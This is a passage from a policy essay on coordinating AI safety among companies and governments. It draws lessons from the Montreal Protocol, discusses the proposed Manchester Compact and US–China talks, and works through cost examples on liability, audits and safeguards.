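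Suspicion of a joint delay is reasonable, because if three leading companies all delay their next models by six months, customers keep paying for the old ones and no rival can overtake. The delay makes the world safer only if the companies use it for testing or research they would otherwise have skipped, and outsiders would need records to check this.

Companies can still cooperate without setting the speed of development. Askell and colleagues recommend joint work on safety problems and opening more of AI development to outside oversight. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that the law already leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests, and he describes several routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But joint research does not remove the reward for being first. A legal limit on speed would remove it without requiring the companies to agree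 with each other.

### What made the Montreal Protocol work

A rule in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to race. Critch and Krueger, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a sign that governments can act together. The treaty cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. It came into force in 1989, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

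The ozone problem was easier than many collective action problems because the largest economies gained from acting whatever others did, whereas a country that acts alone in a prisoner's dilemma loses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate from the time that cutting CFCs on its own would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion.

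Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty changed their incentives. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to help pay for the change. Chemical companies' incentives also helped. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some were well placed to profit from a ban by selling substitutes.

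Zwetsloot and Dafoe list four things that international norms need, and AI compares badly with CFCs on most of them.

| What a norm needs | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of the problem | A thinning ozone layer that scientists could measure | Governments disagree about how likely a loss of control is |
| Agreement on where to draw the line | Tonnes of named chemicals | Computing power is a rough measure, but a small model can also be dangerous |
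| A way to monitor the line | Production reports and samples of the air | Outsiders can see a large data centre but not what it is computing |
| A way to punish cheating | Restrictions on trade | Restrictions on chips are possible, but rivals also use them to gain an advantage |

In 2018, scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. None of these measurements relied on the factories' own records. An AI company that broke a limit on training would leave no comparable trace, so inspectors would need access to its chips, its staff or data on its electricity use.

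AI shares one useful feature with CFCs, in that a few companies and countries produce most of the dangerous product. It is less clear whether governments have a reason to cut back on AI alone, as the United States did with CFCs, and that feature matters most. A government has such a reason if it believes its own AI might escape control, but not if it mainly fears falling behind. AI also lacks a safe substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that customers and armies want.

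Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example of success, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is less comforting because it eventually ended. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles, and it held until the United States withdrew in 2002. An agreement between rivals can therefore be useful for a long time without being permanent.

### Britain's compact and the US–China talks

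On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four goals. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI does good.

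The first goal is close to Critch and Krueger's idea of control, so Burnham is seeking a delegation remedy through an international agreement. The announcement names no penalty for a country that ignores the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reluctance, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could delay domestic rules if the talks stall.

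The United States and China have agreed on even less in writing. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that after a meeting in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said he and President Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Trump gave no details. Voice of America (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included it.

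The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because neither side has to trust the other very much. In Critch's story of a war that starts with a faulty detector, a quick call could reveal the mistake. The channel would not help if one side wanted to conceal what its AI had done.

### How the two kinds of remedy depend on each other

Organisations can start using the delegation account's remedies sooner, but the incentive account's remedies can address more of the harm that arises between organisations.

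| Remedy | Who must act | Can one actor adopt it alone? | Evidence that it works | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on authority | Organisations that run agents | Yes, for its own agents | Little for AI agents | Other agents misread the delay |
| Shared records | Every organisation in the chain | Only for its own part | Petrol price reports revealed the effect of software | Rivals use the records to coordinate prices |
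| Human sign-off | Organisations that run agents | Yes, but it loses speed | Weak when reviewers are overloaded | The reviewer takes the blame without real control |
| Limits on scope | Organisations that run agents | Yes, but it may lose business | Little for AI agents | Customers move to less limited systems |
| Automatic halts | Regulators and shared platforms | Rarely | Encouraging in the US, poor in China | Agents rush to act before the halt |
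| Liability | Courts and legislatures | A large state or country can | Good for drugs, weaker for shared harm | Companies hide incidents |
| Licences and audits | Governments | A large state or country can | Good for aircraft, untested for AI | Regulators rely on the companies they check |
| Agreements among rivals | Most leading companies | No | Little for AI | Companies form a cartel |
| Treaties | The main AI powers | No | Strong for CFCs, temporary for missile defence | Careful countries fall behind cheats |

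In practice, each kind of remedy is weak without the other. Suppose shared records would cost a company $3 million a year, save it $1 million in losses from its own agents' mistakes, and save other people $5 million. Society would gain a net $3 million, but the company would lose $2 million and fall behind any rival that kept no records, so it would have no commercial reason to adopt them.

A government could fine companies $10 million for not keeping the records. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the expected fine would be $1 million, and a company would still save money by breaking the rule. If they caught half, the expected fine would be $5 million and the company would comply. Its rivals would have to pay for the same safeguard, so being careful would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

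Most other rules depend on records too. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on what agents may do without knowing what they did and for whom. Companies that keep poor records would therefore be the hardest to catch, unless failing to keep records is itself an offence. Illinois partly takes this approach, since it can fine a developer for failing to report a serious incident or commission an audit.

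The most promising remedies for harm with no one to blame tend to draw on both accounts. The delegation account explains what a safeguard has to do inside a chain of agents, and the incentive account explains why somebody must require it of all competitors at once. Circuit breakers meet both requirements, which may be why they are among the few remedies with a real track record.

### Are rules on competition too slow?

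A critic of the incentive account could accept all this and reply that governments will act too late. Illinois audits start in 2028, and the Manchester Compact is only a proposal. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and federal lawmakers might also undo the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such attempt in the House of Representatives.

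There is also a case for waiting. Bengio and colleagues point out that acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, though waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

The record so far suggests that rules are difficult but achievable. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US market for AI, according to Dougherty (2026), so a large developer can hardly ignore those states. Not all federal proposals would weaken the rules. A Senate draft would override state laws but would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

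Disasters can speed up legislation. In 1937 a US company sold a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress had discussed drug safety for some time, but it required companies to show that new drugs were safe only after these deaths. The break-in at Hugging Face has had a similar but smaller effect. Members of both parties cited it when they introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

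Relying on disasters to prompt action is a poor plan if the first one could be irreversible. Regulators responded to the flash crash in only five weeks because they already had authority over the exchanges, and the exchanges already kept detailed records of every trade. Governments could give a regulator similar powers over AI before agreeing on how it should use them.

### Do better safeguards speed up deployment?

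The delegation account's remedies face the opposite objection, that they make it easier to deploy AI sooner and more widely. The debt-collection firms showed how better delegation can leave everyone worse off, and safeguards that make agents more attractive to buyers could do the same. The objection holds only for some safeguards, depending on whom they protect.

The company in the earlier example gains 10 from using an AI system and loses 100 if the system fails, while other people lose 900. Backing up its files might halve the company's own loss. A safeguard that stops the system before damage spreads to outside networks might cut other people's losses from 900 to 200.

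| | No safeguard | Safeguard for the company | Safeguard for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the company if the system fails | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Loss to other people if it fails | 900 | 900 | 200 |
| The company uses the system if the chance of failure is | Below 10% | Below 20% | Below 10% |
| Expected result for everyone at a 12% chance | 0 (not in use) | −104 | 0 (not in use) |
| Expected result for everyone at an 8% chance | −70 | −66 | −14 |

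The safeguard that protects the company does harm when the chance of failure is 12%, because it leads the company to deploy a system that is still dangerous to others. The safeguard that protects other people does not speed up deployment, and when the chance of failure is 8% it removes most of the expected loss. But the company gains nothing from it, so it would not pay for it voluntarily. Without liability or a legal requirement, companies will tend to buy the safeguards that speed up deployment and leave out the ones that protect other people.
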